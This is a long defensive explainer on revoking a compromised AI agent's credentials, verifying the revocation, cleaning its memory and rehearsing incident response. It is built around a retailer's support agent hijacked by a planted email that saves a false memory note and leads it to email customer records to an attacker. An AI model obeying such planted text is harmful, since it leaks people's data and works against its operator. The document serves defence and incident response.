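The paper proposes recording which source of authority each job relies on. When A's authority ends, a job that relied on A can continue only if B's authority is sufficient by itself and the system checks the job again under B. The system has to switch from A to B in a single step, keeping the same operation and no wider effects. If the job needed A and B together, it has to stop.

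To apply this rule, an operator needs to know who granted each permission, which a list of current permissions doesn't show. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the company revokes the permission of the agent's manager. The system must block the export if the agent's authority came only through the manager, but may allow it if the company had also authorised the agent directly. Before the revocation, the list of permissions is the same in both cases.

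Choi and colleagues work out how much information a system must keep to decide such cases correctly. Without revocation, one bit per agent is enough for each permission. With revocation, the requirement grows with the square of the number of agents. For 1,000 agents, it rises from 1,000 bits to about a million, or 125 kilobytes. A database can easily store that much, so saving space is no reason to discard the history of grants.

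Language models don't keep track of that history reliably. The researchers tested models on pairs of cases with the same current permissions, the same revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model scored a point only if it answered both cases in a pair correctly. Four open models that received short summaries of events scored between 0 and 2 out of 16. When the system also gave them the correct decision from a trusted record, they scored 15 or 16.

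GPT-5.6 scored 30 out of 32 with the full history and 0 out of 32 with summaries. The summaries were identical within each pair, so no model could have answered both cases correctly. Two other models scored 57 and 61 out of 96 when they kept their own notes as events arrived, and 94 and 88 when they received an exact record of the grants.

A final test compared advice with enforcement. In the first set of 128 cases, the system only advised the model, which attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all eight took effect. In the second set of 128, the system checked the record before carrying out an action. The model again attempted eight unauthorised actions, but none took effect. All the cases were artificial, but they suggest that the retailer's payment system should look up whether a refund is still authorised instead of asking the refund agent.

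### Retiring one source of authority

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* turns these requirements into a procedure for reaching what it calls root-scoped quiescence. A "root" is a source of authority, such as a manager's approval, and it is quiescent when it can cause no further effects. Work under other roots can continue. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Retire the authority.** The issuer permanently records that it has ended. From then on, the issuer refuses to grant, delegate or extend anything under it. In the same step, the issuer fixes a list of every place where the authority could still have an effect, and a list of the messages already sent under it.
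2. **Find the work that relies on it.** This includes tasks, tokens, queue entries, timers and reservations. A job with another sufficient source of authority can switch to that one.
3. **Place a barrier at each provider.** The barrier goes where the provider commits effects, such as the point at which a payment system releases money. It refuses anything that relies on the retired authority. The provider issues a receipt for each operation it accepted before the barrier was in place.
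4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message needs exactly one recorded outcome: the recipient accepted it as a job on its list, a barrier refused it, or an enforced deadline passed.
5. **Combine the evidence.** Each provider signs a report, and a separate program returns yes, no or unknown.

The first step alone can't stop effects, because a worker may already have everything it needs to act. A provider can still accept that worker's request between the first and third steps. Each provider therefore uses the order of events in its own log to decide whether an operation came before or after the barrier, so companies don't have to compare clocks.

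Step 4 covers requests in transit, which separate checks would miss. The support agent's host could correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the refund agent could correctly report an empty inbox, while a request is still travelling between them.

The final answer is "no" if there is evidence of live work, an unaccounted message or an effect that got past a barrier. It is "unknown" if there is no such evidence but some report is missing or contradictory, and waiting longer never changes that to "yes". It is "yes" only if every place on the list has a barrier and every job and message has a recorded outcome.

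The paper tests the procedure with a program that runs on one machine. A worker process confirmed that it had scheduled an effect, and the controller sent a cancellation. The worker acknowledged the cancellation but attempted the effect anyway. The effect went through in both cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case where the controller retired the authority but placed no barrier. With a barrier, the program rejected the effect in all four cases: two ordinary ones, one after a restart, and one where a second process had started with an out-of-date copy of the records.

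These were seven of 17 cases, and all 17 had the expected outcome. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected 44 deliberately altered records. This is good evidence that the program follows its design, but the suite is small, and its effects were only entries in a local file, with no real payment company, mail service or MCP server involved.

The paper also proves that the procedure never returns a false "yes", provided its assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that the list from step 1 is complete. If the retailer left the courier's webhook off the list, the program could return "yes" even though the webhook could still start the agent.

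Some services can't provide evidence that delegated or queued work has stopped. If a provider offers no barrier, reliable status, enforced expiry or receipts, an operator may be unable to tell from outside whether a late payment is still possible. No program could tell either, so "unknown" is the correct answer. Many operators would probably get that answer today, since an acknowledged cancellation in MCP or A2A isn't enough evidence. They would at least know which service to isolate or telephone.

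### The refund that the support agent had handed on

The retailer's refund agent is a shared worker of this kind, because it takes requests from both the support agent and customer-service staff. Shutting it down would stop the staff's refunds too. Revoking only the support agent's token would still let the $240 refund through.

The procedure works only if each refund records who requested it. If the refund agent submits every refund under its own name, the payment system can only refuse all of them or none. The credentials plan's check before payment must therefore look up the authority of both the requester and the refund agent.

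At 16:51 the engineer disables the support agent's identity and, in the same step, retires its authority to request refunds. The refund agent stops accepting the support agent's requests. At 16:55 the engineer places the barrier in the payment system, which from then on refuses to pay any refund that relies on the retired authority. The $240 refund is in the queue for the 18:00 payment run, so the system marks it as refused.

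Suppose the queue contains 12 refunds that the support agent requested, most of them for genuine customers. Staff can check each one against the order and approve it under their own authority. At three minutes each, this takes 36 minutes, so the genuine refunds can still go out at 18:00.

The $240 refund could also have been somewhere else when the barrier took effect. The last column applies if the retailer has accounted for everything else.

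| Where the refund is at 16:55 | What the retailer does | Can the support agent's authority still be ruled out as a source of new refunds? |
|---|---|---|
| In a message on its way to the refund agent | The refund agent refuses it on arrival and records the refusal | No, until it records the refusal |
| In the queue for 18:00 | The payment system marks it as refused | Yes, once it is marked |
| In the queue, with a manager's separate approval | The payment system switches it to the manager's authority, for the same order and amount | Yes, once it records the switch |
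| Accepted by the bank at 16:54 | The payment system records the bank's receipt | Yes, although the money has gone |
| Sent to a bank that provides neither a status nor a receipt | Staff telephone the bank and block further refunds on the order | Unknown, until the bank supplies evidence |

In the fourth row, "yes" means that the support agent's authority can't cause another refund. The retailer still has to recover the $240, which is a separate task that needs its own approval.

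## Checking that revocation took effect

At 16:52 on Wednesday the engineer revokes the support agent's grants, and the issuer reports success. Suppose the issuer also sends a notice to a server on the retailer's network, which stores it and confirms receipt. The server should forward the notice to the gateway, but a firewall rule blocks the connection. The gateway still has the agent's permission cached, so it keeps allowing the agent's calls, even though every status the engineer can see suggests that the revocation worked.

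The server in this example followed the delivery standard. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, tells receivers to reply as soon as they have validated and stored a notice, and to do any further work afterwards so that the sender doesn't have to wait. The success code therefore confirms only delivery. After confirming a notice, a receiver can't rely on the sender to resend it, so a later failure may go unrepaired.

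### Six stages from the order to the effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Yes |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice | Yes |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | Yes |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | Yes |
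| C4 | Every gateway has stored an instruction to refuse the agent and issued a receipt | No |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has come through any gateway during a set period after the revocation | No |

They call a revocation complete only if C0 holds and both C4 and C5 hold for every gateway. C1, C2 and C3 show how far the notice has travelled but don't count towards the verdict.

The evidence for C5 has to come from records in the system where the effect would appear, such as the mail server's log of sent messages, because a gateway's own reply could be wrong. The verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that the operator listed in advance, so it can't rule out a harmful call made through an unlisted gateway or after that period.

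### Why a stored notice can't settle the question

Evidence from C0 to C3 is not enough to determine whether a revocation is complete. The issuer's record, the queue entry, the acknowledgement and the stored notice can be identical whether all the gateways receive the notice and refuse the agent, or one gateway never receives it and a harmful call goes through. A program that uses only this evidence has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will either report the failed revocation as complete or be unable to confirm the successful one.

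A better program wouldn't help, because the necessary information isn't in its input. The operator needs a further guarantee, for example that each gateway fails closed after a minute without contact with the receiver. A stored notice and a short wait might then be enough, but the operator would still have to check that the gateways behave this way.

Receipts from the gateways aren't enough either. Liu and colleagues compared three rules on eight artificial cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as completion wrongly passed all seven others, and a rule that accepted C4 wrongly passed five. In two of those five, the observation period was still open or evidence about effects was missing, and in the other three, the evidence showed a violation.

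The third rule, a monitor that checks the whole sequence, made no mistakes. However, the researchers had designed the cases to test this monitor, so the result mainly confirms that it works as specified. Under its specification, a late receipt never cancels a violation. For example, if a gateway lets a harmful email through at 16:55 and confirms the revocation at 17:00, the monitor still reports the violation.

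### What happened when one receiver lost its connection

Liu and colleagues then created the fault on 16 cloud machines. Eight ran gateways, and two ran receivers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways. The other six ran the issuer and its database, the two services where effects would appear, a program that made the calls, and a controller that caused the fault. The issuer was Keycloak, an open-source system for managing logins and permissions.

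The test used 225 calls, each of which would create a file or add a database row if a gateway allowed it. The researchers assigned 113 calls to A's gateways and 112 to B's. They ran 30 blocks, each with three phases:

- **Normal delivery:** Keycloak ended a session and both receivers passed the notice to their gateways. The program then attempted all 225 calls.
- **Fault:** A firewall rule stopped B from passing the notice to its gateways. B could still receive notices from Keycloak, and its gateways could still carry calls.
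- **Recovery:** The controller removed the rule, B passed the notice on, and the program attempted the calls again.

Half of the blocks began with normal delivery and half with the fault. Recovery always followed the fault.

| Phase | B's reply to Keycloak | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Success | 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | Success | 0 | 112 of 225 |
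| Recovery | Success, kept from the fault phase | 4 | 0 of 225 |

Every block gave these results, and so did all 30 blocks on a second set of 16 machines. The researchers counted the files and database rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies. The same gateways refused every call once the connection was restored, so the missing connection caused the failure.

The 112 calls are 49.78% of the total, but this percentage depends on how the researchers assigned calls to gateways. If the fault had affected only one gateway with 28 calls, the figure would have been 12.4%. The percentage is therefore not an estimate of how often real systems fail, and repeating the same arrangement 60 times does not make it one. The experiment does show that an issuer can record a successful delivery while half of the gateways still accept the agent's calls.

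The failure also occurred with Open Policy Agent, a separately developed program for making access decisions. In a smaller test on one machine, the researchers cut off updates to the part that controlled file operations. All 112 file operations took effect, while the other part refused all 113 database operations.

They also tried having a receiver fetch notices from Keycloak instead of waiting for Keycloak to send them. The receiver's gateway refused all 225 calls made after it got the notice. But fetching wouldn't have repaired the earlier fault, because Keycloak no longer treated the notice as pending after B acknowledged it. A second delivery route helps only if something detects missing receipts and triggers a new delivery.

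### A live agent under the same fault

Liu and colleagues ran an unmodified agent to see how it reacts when a gateway refuses a call, which a fixed list of calls can't show. The agent came from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools, and used the model gpt-4.1-mini. It attempted ten file and database tasks twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, full enforcement, and the fault. The revocation came after the agent's first tool call finished but before the agent saw the result.

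| | Full enforcement | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145, in 16 runs |

The agent made far fewer calls under full enforcement, where repeated failures gave it a reason to stop, so the two totals don't reflect equal amounts of work. The difference in access is still clear, because the gateways refused every later call under full enforcement and allowed every one in the other condition. The agent passed the benchmark's check in only 4 of the 60 runs, so the number of effects may be a poor guide to what a more capable agent would do with the same access.

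The 145 effects are changes to files and databases, so the count excludes calls that only read data. For the retailer, an unauthorised look at a customer's record is already a loss, and a test for changes alone would miss it.

### Two hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues also report two unfavorable results. In the first, they simulated ten ways of spreading revocations among 1,000 gateways. Their preferred method sends notices directly, and gateways that miss one can get it from other gateways or from a shared log. They set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway and compared this method with a simpler one, in which gateways read a log at intervals.

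| Gateways cut off from direct notices | Method | Calls accepted after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Direct notices with repair | 0.877 | 8.001 |
| 20% | Reading a log | 50.549 | 6.001 |
| 50% | Direct notices with repair | 1.663 | 9.501 |
| 50% | Reading a log | 50.549 | 6.001 |

In a simulation, direct notices with repair exceeded the limit when half of the gateways were cut off, and so failed the researchers' test, but they still allowed only about one-thirtieth as many calls as reading the log. At the simulated rate of 9.5 messages per gateway, a company with eight gateways would need 76 messages, which is little traffic for such a large reduction in calls. The failure matters more to an operator whose network can't carry the extra traffic.

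The second hypothesis was that a risk-based schedule would reduce harm and unauthorised effects by at least 30% compared with a uniform one. It achieved neither reduction in 204 runs of MCPMark tasks. Its estimated results were slightly worse than the uniform schedule's, but too uncertain to show that it makes things worse. The retailer therefore has no evidence from this test for checking only the gateways that look riskiest.

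### Slow revocation in a working service

Revocation can also be slow when nothing has broken. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports tests in which the security company Aikido deleted Google API keys and then sent three to five requests a second with each one. In ten trials, the deleted keys kept working for nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google's console had displayed a message that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests".

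Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Two of its other credential types stopped working much sooner after deletion. Newer keys for its Gemini models took about a minute, and service account keys, which belong to software, took about five seconds.

The deletion also reached some servers before others, so the old keys worked for some requests and failed for others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial but only 5% in another. An engineer who sent one test request at that point in the second trial would probably have been refused, and might have concluded that the key no longer worked. If each request had independently had a 5% chance of success, the engineer would have needed to send 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

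Success rates also varied by location. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. An operator should therefore test from several places. Leon advises assuming that deleting one of these keys takes 30 minutes, and notes that sending requests faster might have revealed a longer delay.

### An acceptance test for the support agent

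The retailer can check its own revocation by trying to use the support agent's old credentials. Verifying containment before agents resume work is also one of ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the three US agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The test has six steps:

1. **List every path.** This includes each copy of the gateway, each service that a thief could call directly, and the issuer, which might still renew a token.
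2. **Prepare a harmless marked call for each path.** The test program could look up an invented customer, or request a refund on a test order that would pay the retailer's own account. Each call carries a unique code.
3. **Start when staff order the revocation.** The program repeats each call every ten seconds with the old credential, and from more than one location if the service is outside the retailer's network.
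4. **Inspect the target system.** Staff search for the codes in the database's query log, the mail server's record of sent messages and the payment system.
5. **Record the time to last success for each path.** The program continues until it has seen no success for several minutes, because one refusal may have come from a server that learned of the revocation early.
6. **Report each path as stopped, still open or unknown.** If the evidence is missing, the answer is "unknown".

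The list in step 1 should come from the retailer's credential inventory, because a single "revoke" button may not revoke every credential. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes a control that cancels access for remote MCP connections, among others. The revocation runs in the background and doesn't affect personal API tokens, browser sessions or OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens.

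An agent's memory also needs checking. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined five memory systems and found that none enforced revocation in every case. In some failures, the system had recorded that a fact was no longer valid but still returned it to the agent. The retailer can test for this by marking an invented note as invalid and then searching for it.

If the retailer has several copies of the gateway, the program has to call each one at its own address. If eight copies shared an address that sent each call to one of them at random, ten test calls would have a 26% chance (0.875¹⁰) of missing any particular copy.

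A refused test call doesn't always show that revocation worked. The engineer blocks the agent's outgoing tools at the gateway at 16:50, so a refusal there doesn't show whether the mail provider would still accept the agent's token from a thief. The program also has to call the provider directly. It needs the signing process, because tokens bound to a private key require a valid signature, and a supply of unused tokens for the invented customer, because customer lookup tokens work only once. The broker can collect those tokens while staff are still deciding whether to revoke access.

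To rule out a broken connection, the program should send the same call with a separate test credential that is still valid. If that call also fails, the refusal of the old credential doesn't show that it was revoked.

The unique codes let investigators separate test calls from an attacker's calls. Leon found that Google's usage graph groups requests made with any deleted key under one label, so it doesn't show which deleted key someone is still trying to use.

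Staff also have to wait long enough for delayed effects to appear. The mail server holds replies for 35 minutes if they contain personal data, and the payment system pays refunds at 18:00. If staff checked at 17:00, they could miss an email or a refund that was still pending.

The results for the support agent might look like this, with invented times:

| Path | Marked call | Where staff look | Last success | Result |
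|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway copies 1 to 7 | Look up an invented customer | Gateway receipts and the database's query log | 16:50 | Stopped |
| Gateway copy 8 | Look up an invented customer | Gateway receipts and the database's query log | 16:53 | Still open: the copy forwards calls, but the customer-records server refuses them |
| Issuer | Renew the mailbox token | The issuer's log of new tokens | 16:51 | Stopped |
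| Mail provider, called directly | Fetch a test email | The provider's access log | 16:54 | Stopped |
| Refund agent | Request a refund on a test order | The payment system, after 18:00 | Accepted at 16:50, never paid | Stopped |
| Customer database | Read one test row with the old key | The database's query log | 17:19 | Stopped |
| Courier's website | Open a test parcel with the old session | The courier provides no log | 17:29 | Unknown |

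Copy 8 does no harm after 16:54 because the customer-records server checks tokens itself. The retailer still has to repair copy 8 or switch it off, since another service behind the same gateway might not make that check. The first reply to the refund request wrongly suggested that the refund would be paid. The refund agent accepted the request, but the payment system refused to pay it.

### How an average hides one stale gateway

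Suppose instead that the services behind the gateway accept any call it lets through. Seven copies of the gateway refuse the agent within 10 seconds of the order, but the eighth accepts its calls for 30 minutes. Different ways of summarising the test give very different impressions:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to last success | 10 seconds |
| Average time to last success | 3 minutes 54 seconds |
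| Longest time to last success | 30 minutes |
| Test calls refused between 10 seconds and 30 minutes | 87.5% |

The revocation lag is the longest of these times, 30 minutes. If the support agent's calls spread evenly across the copies, about 38 would get through in that time. An attacker with a stolen token who found the eighth copy could send every call there. At the agent's normal pace, 300 calls would get through, and the attacker might work much faster.

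If the eighth copy didn't respond to the test program at all, leaving it out of the calculation would make the summary look even better, with an average of 10 seconds and a refusal rate of 100%. But the copy may have lost only its connection to the test program and could still be accepting the agent's calls. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* doesn't count a timeout as success. The retailer should likewise report that copy as unknown and isolate it until staff can inspect it.

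## Cleaning up, restoring the agent and rehearsing the response

By Wednesday evening the services reject the support agent's old credentials, but the false note it saved on Monday is still in its memory. If staff restart the agent with new credentials, it will read the note again and start leaking records again. The retailer has to find the cause and remove it before turning the mailbox back on.

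### What the US guide covers

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sorts its ten voluntary practices into five stages. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

| Stage | Practices | What the retailer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Narrow permissions, a quick way to stop the agent, drills |
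| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Decoys, and logs the agent can't alter |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Stopping the activity | Nearly all of it, except saving model weights |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before a restart | Nearly all of it, except the advice on training |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Warning customers and meeting legal duties |

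The three agencies wrote mainly for developers and testers, but they say the practices "may also apply to deployers". CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The guide concerns agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. It counts an attacker's planted text as an instruction, so the retailer's hijack falls outside its definition of an incident. That matters little at 16:30 on Wednesday, because staff don't yet know whether someone attacked the agent or it malfunctioned, and they would take the same first steps either way. For attacks, NIST also has a general incident response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update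 this guide for AI, possibly with separate parts for cyberattacks and for misuse or malfunction.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the guide recommends monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but leaves out the identities, OAuth grants and API tokens through which a deployed agent acts. This gap matters for the retailer, which can't see inside a model it rents but can see which credential was used to open each record. The guide's response stage does include revoking credentials, according to a lawyer's summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

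### Copying the evidence before wiping anything

Deleting the agent's memory and reinstalling the agent is the quickest way to clean it, but this also destroys the best evidence of how the attacker got in. The agent's current context is the easiest evidence to lose, because it may disappear when the process stops unless the host logs every request it sends to the model.

Once the gateway block at 16:50 stops the agent from sending email or requesting refunds, staff have some time to pause its process and copy the context before shutting it down. If the agent has a network connection that doesn't pass through the gateway, they should stop it at once, even though they will lose any context they haven't copied.

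Staff should then copy:

- the whole persistent memory, with its history of changes
- the logs from the gateway, mail server, customer database and payment system
- the replies still waiting on the mail server, and the calls that the gateway refused
- the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and model version

They should store the copies where the agent can't reach them and record each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

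The evidence still contains the attacker's instructions. If an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the logs, those instructions could hijack that assistant too, so any model that reads the logs should have no tools. According to National Law Review, the guide also recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

Staff also need logs that go back far enough to cover delays in detecting or reporting an incident. The Mitiga executive reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach. Keeping the support agent's call logs for 90 days would cover both delays and take about 6.5 gigabytes of storage. The retailer should settle the retention period with its lawyers before an incident.

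### Tracing the harm back to the email

Investigators start with the tool call at 14:00 on Wednesday, in which the agent emailed a customer's record to a stranger. They search the agent's context at that moment for the stranger's address and find it in a note about wholesale accounts. The memory log shows that the agent saved the note on Monday at 09:00, in a session where it had read one email, which contains the same address.

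The search is harder if the agent reworded the instruction. Investigators must then list everything the agent read in Monday's session and replay the session in an isolated copy, leaving out one item at a time. They must run each version several times because a model can respond differently to the same input. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that this makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If the agent saves the false note in 14 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email is almost certainly the cause.

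Once they have the email, investigators work forwards from it. The call at 14:00 is only the first harmful one that anyone has found, and there may be earlier ones. They also need to find:

- **Other copies of the email.** An attacker may have sent variations from several addresses, so a search for the sender isn't enough. Investigators should also search for the destination address and for distinctive phrases.
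- **Other sessions that read the note.** The agent handled about 4,650 emails between Monday 09:00 and Wednesday 16:50. If the host adds every note to every session, all of those sessions read it.
- **Other agents.** The refund agent may have received text from an affected session, and an assistant that summarises difficult emails for staff may have read the original.

Reviewing 4,650 sessions at three minutes each would take more than 230 hours. A program can narrow the search by flagging sessions where the agent opened a record that didn't belong to the sender, or wrote to an address that wasn't on file. Staff should also check a sample of the rest, since an attacker may have done something the program doesn't look for.

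### Replacing every secret the agent could have read

The retailer should replace every secret that entered the agent's context or that the agent could have read in its files, its settings or the mailbox. Waiting for signs of misuse is risky because a thief may not use a copied key for weeks.

The list of passwords to change is longer than the credential inventory because it includes passwords the agent could find in old mail. For example, a colleague may have emailed a supplier's password to the support address in 2024. Staff can leave that password unchanged only if a complete mail server log shows that nobody opened the message. Customers also email their passwords, and the retailer has to warn them because it can't change those passwords itself.

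The retailer needs to replace a secret held in the broker only if the attacker might have reached the broker.

For each exposed key, staff should check the issuing service's log for use since Monday 09:00, when the exposure could have begun. They should also look for anything an attacker could have created with the key, such as a second key, a new account or a rule that forwards incoming mail, because replacing the original key wouldn't remove any of these.

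Damage can follow a leak quickly. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, recently told some users of its hosted service that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had leaked. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust.

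Replacing keys can be slow even for specialists. In May 2026, CISA learned from a reporter that keys to its AWS systems were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that replacing them took longer than CISA expected, because its systems were complex and connected to its partners' systems. CISA had no written procedure for this kind of incident and had to write one while responding.

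### Removing the false note and what came from it

Suppose the false note says that wholesale customers want copies of their records sent to a certain address. At 02:00 on Tuesday, the memory system condenses 40 notes about wholesale accounts into one summary that includes the address. If staff delete only Monday's note, the agent can still find the address in the summary and keep sending records there.

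To delete by source, staff need a record of which notes went into each summary. They can then delete the false note and the summary that used it, and build a new summary from the other 39 notes. Without that record, they have to delete every summary written since Monday 09:00.

Any session that read the false note could have saved something else false, so staff have to treat the notes from those sessions as suspect too. If the host adds every note to every session, the suspect notes include everything the agent has saved since Monday morning, and deleting notes by source removes as much as restoring an old copy would.

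| Method | What it requires | What the retailer loses | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore Monday's 03:00 copy | Regular copies and a known starting time | Every note since 03:00 on Monday | Anything an attacker planted earlier |
| Delete by source | A record of where each note and summary came from | The affected notes | Text whose source the system didn't record |
| Erase all memory | Nothing | Every note | Nothing in memory |

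The support agent should restart without its old memory, because the facts it needs are already in the customer and order databases. An assistant that has spent a year learning how an executive works would lose much more, so its operator has a better reason to record where each memory came from.

Whichever method the retailer chooses, staff should remove the malicious email from the agent's mailbox, or the agent may read it again and save the same note. They should also delete the false note completely instead of marking it invalid, since some memory systems keep returning facts marked that way. Staff can then search for the attacker's address and send a test request about a wholesale account to check whether the agent still retrieves the note.

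### What the retailer can undo

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, in guidance quoted by TinyFish, which makes web agents. Some of the support agent's actions can be reversed much more fully than others.

If the agent did nothing but alternate between looking up customers and emailing their records, it wrote up to 850 emails between 14:00 and 16:50. The mail server holds each email for 35 minutes, so up to 675 had gone out by the time of the order and 175 were still waiting.

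| Effect | Can the retailer reverse it? | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 175 emails held on the mail server | Yes | Copy them as evidence, then cancel them |
| A changed delivery address | Usually | Restore the old address, unless the customer has changed it since |
| A $240 refund in the queue | Yes | Refuse it |
| A $240 refund already paid | Only with someone else's help | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money |
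| A false promise to a customer | No | Correct it or honour it |
| Up to 675 customer records sent out | No | Tell the customers, and report the breach where the law requires it |

A named employee should approve each of these repairs under their own account. Staff shouldn't ask the support agent to repair its own work, because they can't yet rely on what it tells them.

### Conditions for turning the agent back on

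National Law Review lists the guide's steps for recovery. The operator rebuilds the agent from software and settings it has verified, tests the monitors and the shutdown mechanism, and replays the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The operator also records what risk remains and who accepted it. For the support agent, this leads to five conditions:

1. **The entry path is closed.** A quarantined model without tools now reads the emails, and the agent has no persistent memory.
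2. **The agent has a new identity.** The old account stays disabled, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm.
3. **Its permissions are narrower.** The agent can open only the verified sender's record and write only to the address on file.
4. **It passes a replay.** Staff send the original email and reworded versions to a test copy that has invented customers and can't send mail outside the company. They then ask about a wholesale account in a new session, because the first compromise took effect two days after the email.
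5. **Staff watch it more closely for two weeks.** They review every reply to a new address and a random sample of 100 others a day.

A few replays in which the agent ignores the malicious instruction are weak evidence that it will always do so. If the agent would follow the instruction one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that it would not do so in any of ten replays. Staff would need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. They should therefore also have a program make the harmful calls directly, to check that the gateway blocks them. If the gateway blocks access to another customer's record, the attack fails even when the model follows the instruction in the email.

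The random sample can also miss leaks. If a hijacked agent sent 2,000 replies a day and leaked one record in each of 20 otherwise ordinary replies, reviewing 100 replies a day would catch at least one leak on about 64% of days. At 30 seconds per reply, the review would take 50 minutes a day.

The retailer can restore access in stages. For the first few days, the agent drafts replies and staff send them. The agent then sends routine replies itself. The retailer restores its access to refund requests last.

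### A drill with a harmless instruction

A discussion around a table is the cheapest way to rehearse. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails. Participants in such a session may discover that nobody knows who is allowed to shut down the mailbox. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives an example exercise with the same problem, in which the security team detects misused credentials but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account.

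Talking through an attack can't show whether anyone would notice a real one. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that CISA sent testers to attack two organisations at their request. At one, the testers took over several workstations and spread to other systems without security staff flagging them. The other organisation detected and isolated the first attempt.

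The retailer can run a live drill on the support agent without risking customers' data:

1. Two organisers create an invented customer and an outside email address that the retailer controls. They don't tell the staff who will respond.
2. They set the mail server to block any message to that address that contains a real customer's data, in case the agent does more than the planted instruction asks.
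3. They email the support address, asking the agent to look up the invented customer and send the record to the test address. The email contains a unique code.
4. If the agent ignores the email, a program makes the same calls with the agent's credentials. Staff still get to practise, and the organisers record that the agent resisted.
5. Staff respond as they would to a real attack, including finding the email that started it. If nobody has noticed after four hours, the organisers tell them.
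6. The organisers record when the harmful calls began, when someone recognised the problem, when someone ordered revocation, and when each service last accepted a test call.

The rehearsal should also include a mock warning from an outside researcher. When a researcher found CISA's leaked keys, nine of his emails went unanswered, according to Help Net Security. A warning sent to the retailer's support address would reach the hijacked agent first, so the retailer needs a separate address where people read security reports.

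The results below are invented. "Most harmful calls" is the agent's rate of 10 calls a minute multiplied by the number of minutes until its own tokens stopped working. The last credential is the courier session, which by then only someone who had stolen it could use.

| | Tuesday, 11:00 | Sunday, 02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 95 min | 110 min |
| Decision lag | 25 min | 390 min |
| Revocation lag: agent's own tokens | 4 min | 4 min |
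| Revocation lag: last credential | 40 min | 75 min |
| Most harmful calls by a hijacked agent | 1,240 | 5,040 |

In the Tuesday drill, the retailer would gain most from faster detection. An automatic check for unrelated lookups that cut the detection lag to 5 minutes would prevent 900 calls. In the Sunday drill, the decision lag matters more, because nobody acted on the alert until someone woke up. A rule that cuts access automatically after 10 minutes would prevent 3,800 calls. Shortening the agent's own tokens from 4 minutes to 1 would prevent only 30 calls in either drill. If the retailer had measured only the total time for each drill, it would have missed these differences and might have spent its money on faster tokens.

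The planted instruction took effect immediately, so these drills don't test a dormant compromise. To test one, the organisers can have a test copy of the agent save a false note on Monday and trigger it on Wednesday. Staff then have to trace the harm across two sessions and remove the note and any summary made from it.
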